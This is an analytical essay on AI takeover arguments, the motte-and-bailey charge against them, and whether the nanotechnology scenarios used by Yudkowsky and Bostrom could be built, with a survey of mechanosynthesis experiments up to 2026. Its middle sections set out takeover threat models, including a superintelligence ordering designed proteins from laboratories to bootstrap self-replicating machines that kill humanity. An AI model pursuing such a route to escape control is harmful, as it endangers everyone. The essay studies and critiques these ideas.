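# AI takeover arguments with and without a stated mechanism, and the motte-and-bailey charge

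## What is in dispute, and what is a motte-and-bailey?

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. The term covers outcomes in which everybody dies and outcomes in which people live on with no say over their future. Novelists wrote about the idea long ago, and over the last dozen years a serious literature on it has developed as well. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, names Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), and says there are many others.

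The usual argument for expecting a takeover has three steps:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work.
2. The goals of that AI differ from human goals.
3. The AI and humanity come into conflict, and the AI wins.

People who believe the first step point out that some AI company executives openly plan to build such a system, that AI may soon do much of the research on AI, and that no known law of physics prevents computers from matching or surpassing the brain. For the second step, they point out that engineers train large language models instead of writing them line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the output scores well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the finished system will pursue. Their favourite comparison is with evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction but produced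 a species that craves ice cream and Doritos.

The third step depends on the view that greater intelligence brings power. *AI can win a conflict against us*, part of AISafety.info's introduction for newcomers, argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, and that the chimpanzees would lose even if they banded together in equal numbers. A superintelligence might also think thousands of times faster than a person, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that no human anticipates. Its victory need not look like a war. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a version of the standard argument in which AI systems gradually come to control the future because their greater intelligence lets them gather more power and resources than people do.

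Whether an AI would win is a separate question from whether it would want to fight. Kraus writes that an AI with the wrong goals might still fail, because intelligence is not the same as power and the imagined obstacles in any takeover story are also places where somebody could stop it. The dispute over nanobots and the motte-and-bailey charge is about whether an AI would win, so both sides can grant, for argument's sake, that the superintelligence exists and that its goals clash with ours.

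*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is the best-known current version of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worried about this problem longer than almost anyone, and Nate Soares is its president. The book's thesis is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and present understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." The first part makes the general case and closes with a chapter called "We'd Lose". The second follows a fictional AI named Sable from the end of its training to the end of humanity. The third calls for a worldwide stop to all research that could lead to superintelligence.

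The book became a New York Times bestseller and drew praise from Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, along with many negative reviews (80,000 Hours, *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, 2026). Even hostile readers treat it as the text to answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that their critics have no standard argument or single text, but say this book comes closest to a canonical case. They fault it for offering parables and analogies instead of evidence.

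### Three kinds of claim

Writers who say that an AI would win differ in how they treat the mechanism, the concrete means by which it would gain control.

A *specific claim* names one mechanism, such as a superintelligence designing molecular-size machines that copy themselves and using them to overpower humanity. For years, scenarios of this type were the best-known illustrations of takeover. On the page *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares still call very small machines a frontier that AI is likely to explore. Sable, the AI in their takeover scenario, eventually develops such machines.

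A *list claim* is the claim that at least one of several mechanisms would work. For example, the AI could grow rich, persuade people, break into computers, or invent a new weapon, and humanity cannot block all of these at once. AISafety.info has a similar list but concludes only that a superintelligence "may well" put together a winning plan. The list presents its items partly as alternatives and partly as pieces to chain into one plan, but only alternatives help the claim survive if one item fails. The last item, "Do things we've never thought of at all", is not a mechanism.

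To make a *mechanism-free claim* is to say that the AI would win without explaining how. Just before its list, AISafety.info compares this to knowing that you would lose to Magnus Carlsen at chess without knowing which moves he would beat you with. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) says that predicting the specifics of what a superintelligence would do "seems impossible today", but that many different pathways appear to converge on catastrophe. It also warns against treating ignorance of the details as if it made good and bad outcomes equally likely; a lottery ticket will either win or lose, but the odds are not fifty-fifty.

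Yudkowsky and Soares more or less hold all three kinds at once. Their Sable story is specific, but in their online notes, *Resources for Part II*, they write that it "isn't a prediction", that they showed several options where they could, and that an outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. They titled their introduction "Hard calls and easy calls" for the same reason. A particular story can fairly illustrate a general claim, but a reader who objects to the story and then hears that it was never the point may feel that the claim has changed. Critics of the takeover argument call this a motte-and-bailey.

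### The castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term "Motte and Bailey Doctrine" in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005) to label one of what he considered the dishonest habits of postmodernist writers. The name refers to a type of medieval castle. The bailey was pleasant land inside a ditch, where people wanted to live. The motte was a mound with a dark, dank stone tower where nobody wanted to live, but which was hard to capture. The defenders held the ditch against light attacks but withdrew to the tower under heavy ones, returning to the bailey once the attackers gave up.

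In an argument, the bailey is a bold position that its holder wants but cannot easily defend, and the motte is a dull one that is easy to defend. One of Shackel's examples is the title of Berger and Luckmann's book *The Social Construction of Reality*. It sounds like an astonishing thesis about the world, but early in the text they say they mean the construction of belief, which is a familiar idea. Shackel also discusses Michel Foucault at length. Foucault wrote that truth is already power, and also that "truth" is to be understood as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel says that if the definition replaces the word throughout, the exciting sentences become ordinary remarks about institutions.

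Shackel objects to the way defenders of a doctrine switch between the two positions, which he calls "systematic vacillation", not to the modest position itself. They make the bold claim when nobody is pressing them and retreat to the safe one when somebody is, and the doctrine survives only because they do this. He thinks the diagnosis is always fatal to the doctrine once somebody has made it, which seems optimistic.

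Nine years later, when the term had caught on, Shackel returned to it in *Motte and Bailey Doctrines* (2014), on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, to correct people who were calling it a fallacy. Strictly, he says, a fallacy is an invalid argument and a doctrine is a body of propositions, so the doctrine itself can't be a fallacy. But it does make fallacies easy to commit. In the crudest, "Motte, therefore Bailey", someone gives good reasons for the modest claim and wins agreement to the bold one. The distinction between doctrine and fallacy matters a great deal when the accused is a movement, because if one person makes the bold claim and another makes the modest one, neither has committed a fallacy. Shackel holds that the charge can still apply when both declare their adherence to the same doctrine, since the person making the modest claim provides cover for the person making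 the bold one.

Most people who use the phrase today learned it, directly or not, from the blogger Scott Alexander. His definition, in Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), is plainer than Shackel's. In it, you make a bold, controversial statement. When somebody challenges it, you say you only meant something obvious and uncontroversial, so the challenger is silly. When the argument is over, you go back to the bold statement.

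In one of his examples, from outside philosophy, a seller of quack medicine tells patients that the treatment cures cancer. When a sceptic presents evidence that it does not, the seller replies, correctly, that sick people need hope and that even a placebo can relieve stress and make a person feel cared for. Once the sceptic leaves, the seller tells the next patient that the treatment cures cancer.

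Suppose instead that the seller takes the word "cancer" off the leaflet, tells old customers that the promise was wrong, and from then on sells only comfort. That seller has narrowed a claim in the face of evidence, which is what people ought to do. The modest position and the concession to the sceptic are the same in both versions, but the seller later says different things to people who did not hear the concession. RationalWiki's *Motte and bailey*, a wiki entry and not a strong authority, adds that a speaker may innocently correct a listener who took the claim too broadly, so long as the speaker intended the narrower reading all along. That intention is hard to check, but because people leave records, it is much easier to check whether the bold claim comes back.

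Alexander also describes the opposite error, the weak man, in which someone attacks a strong position by substituting a weaker one held by a real but unrepresentative opponent. In a motte-and-bailey, the arguer substitutes a stronger position to defend a weak one. Two people who know both terms can accuse each other of these errors indefinitely. Alexander advises dropping the disputed label and stating the actual proposition, which makes any change of subject obvious.

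A critic who treats the nanobot story as the whole case for takeover risks weak-manning it, while a defender who dismisses the story as a mere illustration risks a motte-and-bailey. Shackel's point about adherents also applies to both sides here. Barnett and colleagues say that the AI safety community has no unifying text, and the looser the community, the harder it is to say that one member's nanobots and another's chess analogy belong to a single doctrine.

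### Two forms of the charge

Critics make the motte-and-bailey charge against takeover arguments in two forms, and much confusion comes from answering one when the critic meant the other.

When the charge concerns *mechanism*, the bold claim is "the AI will kill us with nanobots". If a chemist objects that the nanobots could not work, the defender replies that the AI would find some way or other. The critic suspects that the defender will return to the nanobot claim once the chemist has left, because a vivid story persuades people whom "some way or other" does not.

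This form of the charge fits Shackel's definition a little awkwardly. His motte is trivially true, whereas "a superintelligence would beat humanity somehow" is a substantial claim and most of what the nanobot story was meant to convey. If the claim is easy to defend, that is because it gives no mechanism for a chemist or an engineer to examine. Critics and defenders disagree about whether this makes the charge unfair or more serious.

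The other form concerns *strength*. The bold claim is "everyone will die", and the modest one is "the risk is not zero". The modest claim fits the role of the motte well, since hardly anyone denies it. Alexander put rough figures on the gap between the two in his review of the book for his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. He places MIRI's probability that AI wipes out humanity at around 95 to 99 percent, though he notes that its people are cagey about the number. He puts most others in AI safety, himself included, at "5 or 15 or 30 percent" for a catastrophic turn against humanity. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI. Kraus thinks such confidence is premature and adds that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

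That last remark is fair, but it can lead to "Motte, therefore Bailey" reasoning. A small chance of extinction may well justify caution, inspections or a treaty, but it does not show that everyone will die, and a reader can agree to the caution without accepting that forecast.

There is nothing wrong with holding a weaker view, though, if the holder says so. In *Book Review*, the reviewer says he is less sure than the authors and adds one word to their title: if anyone builds it, everyone "(probably)" dies. MIRI is also open about which view it holds. *The Problem* quotes a widely endorsed statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and directly afterwards gives MIRI's own much stronger view, that with present methods "the expected outcome is human extinction".

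The same writers have faced a similar accusation over how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. When someone posted the accusation as a meme titled *The fast takeoff motte/bailey*, one commenter asked for an example of a person making the move, and another pointed to discussions that people at MIRI held in 2021. The first commenter was right to ask, because to support the charge a critic must show the bold claim, the retreat under challenge, and the return to the bold claim, all from the same person or from people who profess the same doctrine.

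An author can also retreat in one of these ways without the other. Someone who drops the nanobot scenario but still puts the risk of takeover at 99 percent has retreated on mechanism but not on strength. Someone who still thinks nanobots are the most likely route, but now puts the total risk at one in twenty, has retreated only on strength.

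## What did the nanotechnology scenarios say, and as what were they offered?

Whether anybody has retreated on mechanism depends on how firmly they advanced the nanotechnology scenario. As a forecast, it is wrong if the AI wins by some other means. As a lower bound, the least that a superintelligence could do, it is wrong if the AI could not do even this much, but not if it wins another way. As an illustration, it only helps the reader picture a more general claim. Writers have offered the scenario in each of these ways, sometimes in more than one at once.

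### When nanotechnology was the threat and AI the rescue

The nanotechnology scenarios began with *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the American engineer Eric Drexler described molecular nanotechnology, meaning molecule-sized machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Drexler expected engineers to make the first such machines from protein, as living cells do, and then use them to build tougher ones. He also warned that, if nobody prepared, runaway replicators could outcompete real bacteria and destroy the biosphere, which people now call the "grey goo" problem. He treated thinking machines as a separate hazard.

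Yudkowsky presented the danger as a forecast in an essay he last updated in 1999. He guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", a few years before the date he attributed to Drexler. He wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" and wanted superintelligence to come first, because he thought nothing else could keep people from destroying the planet. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Ben Garfinkel, 2022) quotes the essay at length. Garfinkel's understanding is that this fear was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI.

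Yudkowsky gave other dates that year on a futurist mailing list. In January, in *Major Technologies*, he expected "a major storm within the next 15 years" unless somebody got a quick win with AI. In March, den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quoted his estimate that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015, that a self-improving AI would most realistically arrive in 2020, and that humanity had at most a 30 percent chance of making it. A July post that appears to be his, *Re: IA vs. AI*, gives 2015 as the year nanotechnology becomes possible. The dates varied, but he meant them as predictions, and they have all passed without molecular nanotechnology.

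It would be unfair to give this much weight, since Yudkowsky was about twenty and later disowned everything he had written before 2003, and Garfinkel says openly that he went looking for bad predictions. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical forum post, also turns the 30 percent into a forecast of at least a 70 percent chance of extinction by nanotechnology, though the original figure covered humanity's chances as a whole. The 1999 texts still show that Yudkowsky believed in molecular nanotechnology, and feared it, years before he described a hostile AI using it, so he did not invent it to support the takeover argument.

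Bostrom also saw AI as the remedy. In a 2002 passage reprinted in the same satirical post, he argues for getting superintelligence early, partly because it would shorten the dangerous gap between the first harmful replicators and adequate defences against them.

Two of Yudkowsky's remarks from 1999 contain a short version of the later scenario. In the essay, he pointed out that laboratories could make any DNA sequence they liked and turn it into the matching protein. A small file sent back from the future could therefore specify a protein that would build a device that would give people nanotechnology overnight. If a superintelligence replaces the time machine, the takeover scenario is nearly complete. The other remark is in an August post, *Re: Singularity?*, in which he imagined self-improving AI code on the world's computer network and a laboratory at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, left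 connected to the internet. Everything would be over, he wrote, "before anyone has time to panic", and he added, "Or at least that's the idea." He was answering somebody who expected a long period of turmoil, and he meant it as good news.

### The AI orders its own hands

By 2008 Yudkowsky had moved the AI to the other side of the story. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote a chapter called "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and it contains the version that later writers repeat. The problem it addresses is that an AI running on a server has no hands. It can send messages, but everything it does in the physical world depends on people and their equipment. The chain of steps that would free it from them goes as follows:

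1. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold. A protein is a long chain of small molecules that crumples into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. An AI that could predict shapes well enough could design proteins for jobs of its choosing.
2. It obtains those proteins from commercial laboratories, which take orders over the internet.
3. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that can follow instructions.
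4. That machine builds a better machine, which builds a better one again, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology and no longer needs human industry.

The chain follows Drexler's progression from protein machines to tougher ones, with a superintelligence doing the engineering quickly. Yudkowsky offered it as an illustration, one imaginable route among others. In the same chapter he warned readers about the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a story more believable as it gains detail, although every added detail makes the whole story less probable.

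Yudkowsky seems to have thought the nanotechnology scenario a rather good one. In the same year, he debated the economist Robin Hanson on how suddenly AI would transform the world. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, according to Garfinkel, he suggested that once an AI had developed the relevant nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred billion billion, in not much more than a week. "Plausibly" is weaker than "probably", but giving such a number suggests that he meant the nanotechnology literally.

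In a passage written by about 2013, which opens with "The concrete illustration I often use", Yudkowsky describes a superintelligence that asks itself what the fastest route to real-world power would be and goes through the steps above, ending with "diamondoid" nanotechnology. He then says it hardly matters what comes next, because from a human point of view "any technology more advanced than molecular nanotech is just overkill". He calls the story an illustration, but he is satisfied with it because it is enough to win, so he is also treating it as a lower bound, though he doesn't use that phrase.

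Bostrom gave the scenario its largest audience. In the takeover chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), he reproduces Yudkowsky's chain in a box as a possible scenario. His own outline is more general. An AI improves itself, prepares in secret, and then acts openly, perhaps beginning with a strike that uses self-replicating weapons based on biotechnology or nanotechnology. He remarks that a machine so good at research could probably devise something more effective than his examples, and that it would not adopt a plan that people today can already see would fail. Bostrom claims that the AI could find some winning plan, and he offers the particular weapons as illustrations.

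### What "lower bound" means

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) gives 43 reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and the second contains the most quoted version of the scenario. He first claims that a sufficiently powerful mind with any decent channel to the outside world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities" that do not depend on human infrastructure. He then offers nanotechnology as "the concrete example I usually use". He says he uses it because other people have analysed in some detail what it could do at a minimum, and "those lower bounds are sufficient to carry the point".

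He then calls this chain "my lower-bound model" of how a powerful intelligence would kill everyone. As before, it goes from proteins to a first tiny factory to machines he calls "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves using sunlight and air and spread around the world, and then everybody dies at about the same moment. He says critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, but that he hears this less since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

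He uses "lower bound" in two senses here. One is a bound on technology, meaning that the laws of physics allow machines at least this good. The other is a bound on what a superintelligence could do to people, which is harder to establish because the AI also has to get from today's laboratories to those machines, quickly and without anybody stopping it. Drexler's calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992), the technical successor to *Engines of Creation*, mostly concern the bound on technology.

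The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the fullest account of how the first kind of bound works. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated how small a library could get. He allowed 100 atoms for each bit of information, which he knew was conservative because DNA uses about 50. Yudkowsky and Soares reason about machines in the same way. They argue that living cells show tiny self-copying factories are possible, and that a clever designer should be able to beat biology because evolution can only accumulate small changes that are each immediately useful. Drexler's calculations then raise the lower bound, and he chose designs that were easy to analyse over designs that would perform best. For instance, he considered computers made of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 rods were easier to reason about than electronics at that scale.

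A bound of this type doesn't depend on any one design. The supplement's example is an artificial red blood cell that the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas worked out on paper in 1998, which would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit of volume as the natural kind. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that his exact design might well fail, and insist only that some design could vastly outperform blood. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but it doesn't explain how to build such a cell. They also admit that an early superintelligence might not be able to build what physics allows. Their "best guess" is that it could, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking and only a short period of experiments.

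Elsewhere, *AGI Ruin* uses the ability to build a nanosystem to mark the point where an AI becomes dangerous. Its example of a powerful act that could stop everyone else from building a lethal AI is nanomachines that destroy the world's specialised AI chips, though Yudkowsky says he does not advocate this. In a later exchange under one of Drexler's forum posts, a reader said he had taken "nanotech" to be a generic stand-in for technology beyond present understanding, and asked how confident Yudkowsky was that the real thing was possible. Yudkowsky replied, "We basically know it's possible", and suggested that people needed an introduction to the work already done. So readers who took nanotechnology as only a placeholder misunderstood him, as did critics who summed up his view as a prediction that AI will kill everyone with diamondoid bacteria.

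The 2025 supplement changes the scenario's role again. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence would not necessarily start with nanotechnology, but that whatever it did would be "at least that decisive". They think the most likely outcome is that it finds "some technology at least as powerful as nanotech, and then humanity just loses", but add that this guess "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book".

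| Date and text | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1986, *Engines of Creation* | Runaway replicators could destroy the biosphere if nobody prepares | Conditional warning, with no AI takeover |
| 1999, Yudkowsky's essay, as quoted by Garfinkel | Nanotechnology "no later than 2010" | Forecast of a separate danger that AI should forestall |
| 2008, Yudkowsky's chapter | The chain from protein folding to nanotechnology, as one imaginable route | Illustration |
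| By about 2013, Yudkowsky | "The concrete illustration I often use"; anything beyond nanotechnology is "overkill" | Illustration, chosen because it would be enough |
| 2014, *Superintelligence* | The same chain as a possible scenario; a real AI could probably do better | Illustration |
| 2022, *AGI Ruin* | "My lower-bound model"; the bounds "are sufficient to carry the point" | Lower bound |
| 2025, online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | "At least as powerful as nanotech"; "isn't critical to the argument" | Lower bound, plus a forecast that leaves the technology open |

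None of these texts after 1999 contains a flat prediction that an AI will use nanobots, but they differ in how much the argument depends on the scenario. In 2022 the scenario was enough to support the argument, and by 2025 the argument no longer needed it. These positions are compatible, since a sufficient route need not be the only one, but a reader who rejected the nanobots in 2022 had more reason to doubt the argument than one who rejected them in 2025. Whether the change amounts to a retreat is a separate question.

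### From diamondoid bacteria to algae

The vocabulary changed too, and Yudkowsky gave some of his reasons for this change. Chemists already used "diamondoid" for a family of small, very stable, cage-shaped hydrocarbons, and nanotechnology enthusiasts used it more loosely for almost any strong, stiff material. "Diamondoid bacteria" appears to be Yudkowsky's coinage, and its earliest known use is in his tweet of 15 September 2021. Drexler had already likened runaway replicators to bacteria.

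The phrase sounds like a laboratory term, but a reader who looks it up finds only Yudkowsky and people quoting him. Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of the AI safety movement, called it "patently ridiculous" and cited it as a reason to dismiss the risk altogether.

In 2023, in a forum discussion of whether such machines were feasible, Yudkowsky said that he had mostly switched from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the old word "causes people to panic about the lack of currently known mechanosynthesis pathways" for diamond. Mechanosynthesis means building by pressing atoms into place with a tool tip. He thought the term invited an objection to one way of making one material, when his claim was about strong materials in general.

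Critics objected at once to the new phrase, "covalently bonded bacteria". A covalent bond is a strong bond in which atoms share electrons, and ordinary bacteria are full of them. Every protein chain is covalent from end to end, though much of what holds the folded chain in shape is weaker, a mixture of forces that Yudkowsky had been summing up as "static cling". Critics said that the phrase therefore described all bacteria, and that nobody could look it up. Yudkowsky answered that he was compressing, for a general audience, the point that machines with strong bonds throughout could tear through living cells because the weakly bound parts of a cell would give way. The criticism doesn't refute that point, but several of his sentences had contrasted biology with covalent bonds outright, and those were wrong as written. Somebody in the discussion proposed "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like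 thing" instead, and the main critic said he would vastly prefer it.

Yudkowsky's talk of covalent bonds was not new in 2023 either. In a blog post about fifteen years earlier, he had contrasted them with the weak forces in proteins as an example of evolution's poor engineering. In 2023 he was trying to turn that explanation into a name.

The biological wording also goes back to 2023, when Yudkowsky described algae on Twitter as tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves and run on "general assemblers", meaning ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. The 2025 supplement opens with algae, ribosomes and kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells and also appears in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples because microscopic factories that run on sunlight and reproduce "already exist", though it may be hard to believe that an AI could build them. Unlike diamondoid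 bacteria, these are examples a sceptic can look up. Yudkowsky and Soares say the technology might count as biotechnology, nanotechnology or something in between.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful about the chemistry this time. They now describe ribosomes as universal only "when it comes to the building blocks of life, at least", and they acknowledge in a footnote that the backbones of proteins are covalent. They still use "static cling", but to describe how proteins hold their folded shape. Critics had corrected Yudkowsky on these points in 2023, though he and Soares do not say that the criticism prompted the changes.

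After discussing algae in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe mechanosynthesis and replicators made of materials like iron or diamond, which could double in number every hour and kill almost everyone at once. This is the familiar scenario with a gentler introduction. They say they left it out of the book because a superintelligence does not need so large an advantage to win, and that for the same reason their takeover story does not assume any general ability to build things atom by atom. They still expect that a real superintelligence "probably will have an utterly overwhelming technological advantage".

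## Could the nanotechnology in those scenarios be built?

The nanotechnology scenario requires machines that can place atoms exactly where a design calls for them and then quickly build copies of themselves outdoors from sunlight and air. Chemists and physicists have mostly argued about placing the atoms, and there have been laboratory results on that since 2025. Almost nobody has tried to build machines that copy themselves this way.

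### Smalley against Drexler

The best-known objection came from Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that no robot arm could assemble things atom by atom. Controlling a reaction means holding several neighbouring atoms at once, and the arm's fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would not all fit. The fingers would also be sticky, so an atom that bonded to them firmly enough to be carried might not come off at the other end.

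Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of this kind, and that enzymes and ribosomes already assemble molecules without them. The two men debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley granted that something like an enzyme could do the job, but asked what it could make, since enzymes work in water and living things make no steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said he meant dry machinery, and neither persuaded the other.

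Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had written a long sceptical critique of Drexler's programme. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* reports that he nonetheless thought Smalley "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis" and had the physical chemistry wrong, though some of Smalley's other criticisms were important. So Smalley did not show that the idea was impossible. His worry about stickiness remains as the engineering problem of whether a given tool will release a given atom on a given surface.

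### The tool that takes its cargo back

People have worked on building this kind of nanotechnology, and *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) gives the fullest account of their progress. Its author, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, simulates nanoscale materials for a living but claims no special expertise in this part of the field.

These people belonged to the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in 2000. By 2010 it had 25 participants at 13 institutions. They wanted to build a machine, perhaps small enough to sit on a desk, that would turn simple gases into diamond-like products with every atom in its place, including the parts for another such machine. According to the Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, the factory would need mains electricity, a cooling system and a supply of something like propane or acetylene,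 whereas the germ in the takeover scenarios would live on air.

Building this nanotechnology would first require showing that a tool can put carbon on diamond. titotal works through a 2004 paper on the problem by David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle, which the Nanofactory Collaboration lists among its publications. The tool tip is a small diamond-like cage with two of its corner atoms replaced by germanium or silicon. Those two atoms hold a pair of carbon atoms, called a dimer. The tool has to carry the dimer to a diamond surface, bond it there and withdraw without it. The tool can't grip by friction at this scale, so it can only hold the dimer by bonding to it. titotal compares this to laying bricks with a hand that is glued to each brick.

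The authors calculated the energy of the whole arrangement at each stage:

1. The tool approaches with the dimer. Once the dimer bonds to the diamond as well as to the tool, the energy falls by about 3 electronvolts, so this step goes easily. (An electronvolt is a tiny unit; breaking one strong chemical bond takes a few of them.)
2. The tool pulls away. Leaving the dimer behind means climbing an energy barrier of about 5 electronvolts. Pulling on the tool can supply that much.
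3. The same pull can also tear the dimer off the diamond and return everything to the start, and this takes less energy than leaving the dimer in place. Nothing in the pull selects the outcome the engineer wants.

The researchers then simulated the motion of the atoms during withdrawal. With germanium in the tip, the placement failed four times out of five, and with silicon it failed every time. They thought one success in five was good enough for a proof of concept but not for manufacturing. They also found that two loaded tools would fuse if they met tip to tip, and that one tool could strip hydrogen from another and ruin itself, which would be a problem for a factory that needs millions of tools working side by side.

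A later paper claimed that the first analysis was too simple and that, in a better simulation, the germanium tool deposited its dimer every time. titotal finds it strange that the atoms would end up in the higher-energy arrangement on every attempt, but admits not knowing enough about how such simulations treat mechanical force to judge the claim. By 2007 the collaboration had computed 65 reaction sequences and nine tool tips, enough in theory to make diamond, graphene and more tools.

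### Ten months on diamond

Moriarty's was the only experimental team to join the Nanofactory Collaboration, which announced in 2008 that he would be the first to test its predictions rigorously in a laboratory. He had about $3 million in funding for five years. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with technological risks, published the project's own estimate that $5 million over five years would be enough for simple diamond structures if no major technical problems arose. Moriarty's grant was smaller, but not hopelessly small. When the physicist Richard Jones criticised the programme that summer, Freitas and Merkle (2008) replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* that he was describing known research challenges, "not showstoppers".

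Moriarty told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor microscope images. Experimenters need images that show individual atoms to know whether a dimer has landed. On silicon, they can fairly easily restore a microscope tip that has lost its atomic sharpness by applying a voltage pulse or pressing the tip into the surface. Diamond is harder than silicon, so the researchers had to move a damaged tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also much harder to prepare than good silicon ones. The group gave up on diamond and switched to silicon, where it used mechanical force to flip atoms back and forth but did not deposit any.

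The experiment never reached the reaction, so it tested neither the simulation in which the tool mostly failed nor the one in which it always worked. It did show that a team can spend years on calculations without noticing that nobody can yet see the surface they are calculating for.

The collaboration had planned to finish prototype mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly and massively parallel assembly by 2023, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. In 2023, titotal wrote that the project had not placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond and that the field was "fairly dead". titotal does not blame the researchers, because most ideas that sound good in theory fail in practice and the researchers were honest about their difficulties.

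titotal then estimates that, at the current rate of research, nanofactories of this kind are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all. Moriarty, whom titotal asked about Yudkowsky's scenario, said that nobody had yet used a microscope probe to build even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

titotal didn't present the 60 years as settling what an AI could do, though people sometimes quote it that way. The analysis of whether AI could speed up the work covers roughly the next decade and assumes no intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems quickly build much better ones. Within those limits, titotal expects AI to help somewhat, with faster code and better control of microscopes, while people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. titotal discusses much more capable AI only briefly, as a guess about one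 speculative technology built on another.

### Carbon on silicon

The field was more active than it appeared from the journals. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), written by someone who co-authored the more recent work, explains that papers on diamondoid mechanosynthesis stopped in 2011 because the researchers began filing patent applications instead. By then they had a company, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, funded by the bank note company and the Canadian government, began publishing in 2025, with Freitas and Merkle among the authors.

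Its method inverts the scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp tip over a flat sample. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, instead moved a flat silicon chip over a surface dotted with upright molecules. Each molecule is both the tip that images the chip and the tool that changes it. In the 2026 experiments, the tool is a small diamondoid cage similar to the 2004 design. A germanium atom at the top holds a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The experimenters remove the iodine with a voltage, switch the voltage off, and then use mechanical force to change the chip, pushing it towards the molecule in tiny steps and pulling it back.

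Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried this on bare silicon. The carbon pair stayed on the chip in 107 of 197 attempts, about 54 percent. In many other attempts, the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. They then replaced the germanium with carbon and shortened the molecule's legs, and the new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. They used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size.

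Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed carbon much more reliably by preparing the silicon surface first. They covered it with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, and removed two hydrogen atoms at each spot where they wanted a pair of carbon atoms. The pair landed as intended in 184 of 197 attempts. They put nine pairs side by side in an X, 18 carbon atoms in all, and added a second pair on top of another to make a chain of four.

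These results partly answer two of the older doubts. Moriarty's remark about three-dimensional structures is no longer quite true, although a four-atom chain is a very rudimentary structure. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond holding the carbon to the tool was slightly stronger than the new bond to the silicon, yet the tool usually released the carbon. Simply comparing bond strengths therefore predicts the outcome badly, which somewhat weakens titotal's suspicion of the later simulation paper, though the surface and the tool are different.

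| Step in the collaboration's plan | Planned date | Published results by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype diamond mechanosynthesis | 2023 | Carbon placed on silicon, not on diamond |
| Programmable assembly of complex structures | 2023 | Patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms, one pair at a time |
| Massively parallel assembly | 2023 | Not attempted |
| Commercial nanofactory | 2030 | Not attempted |

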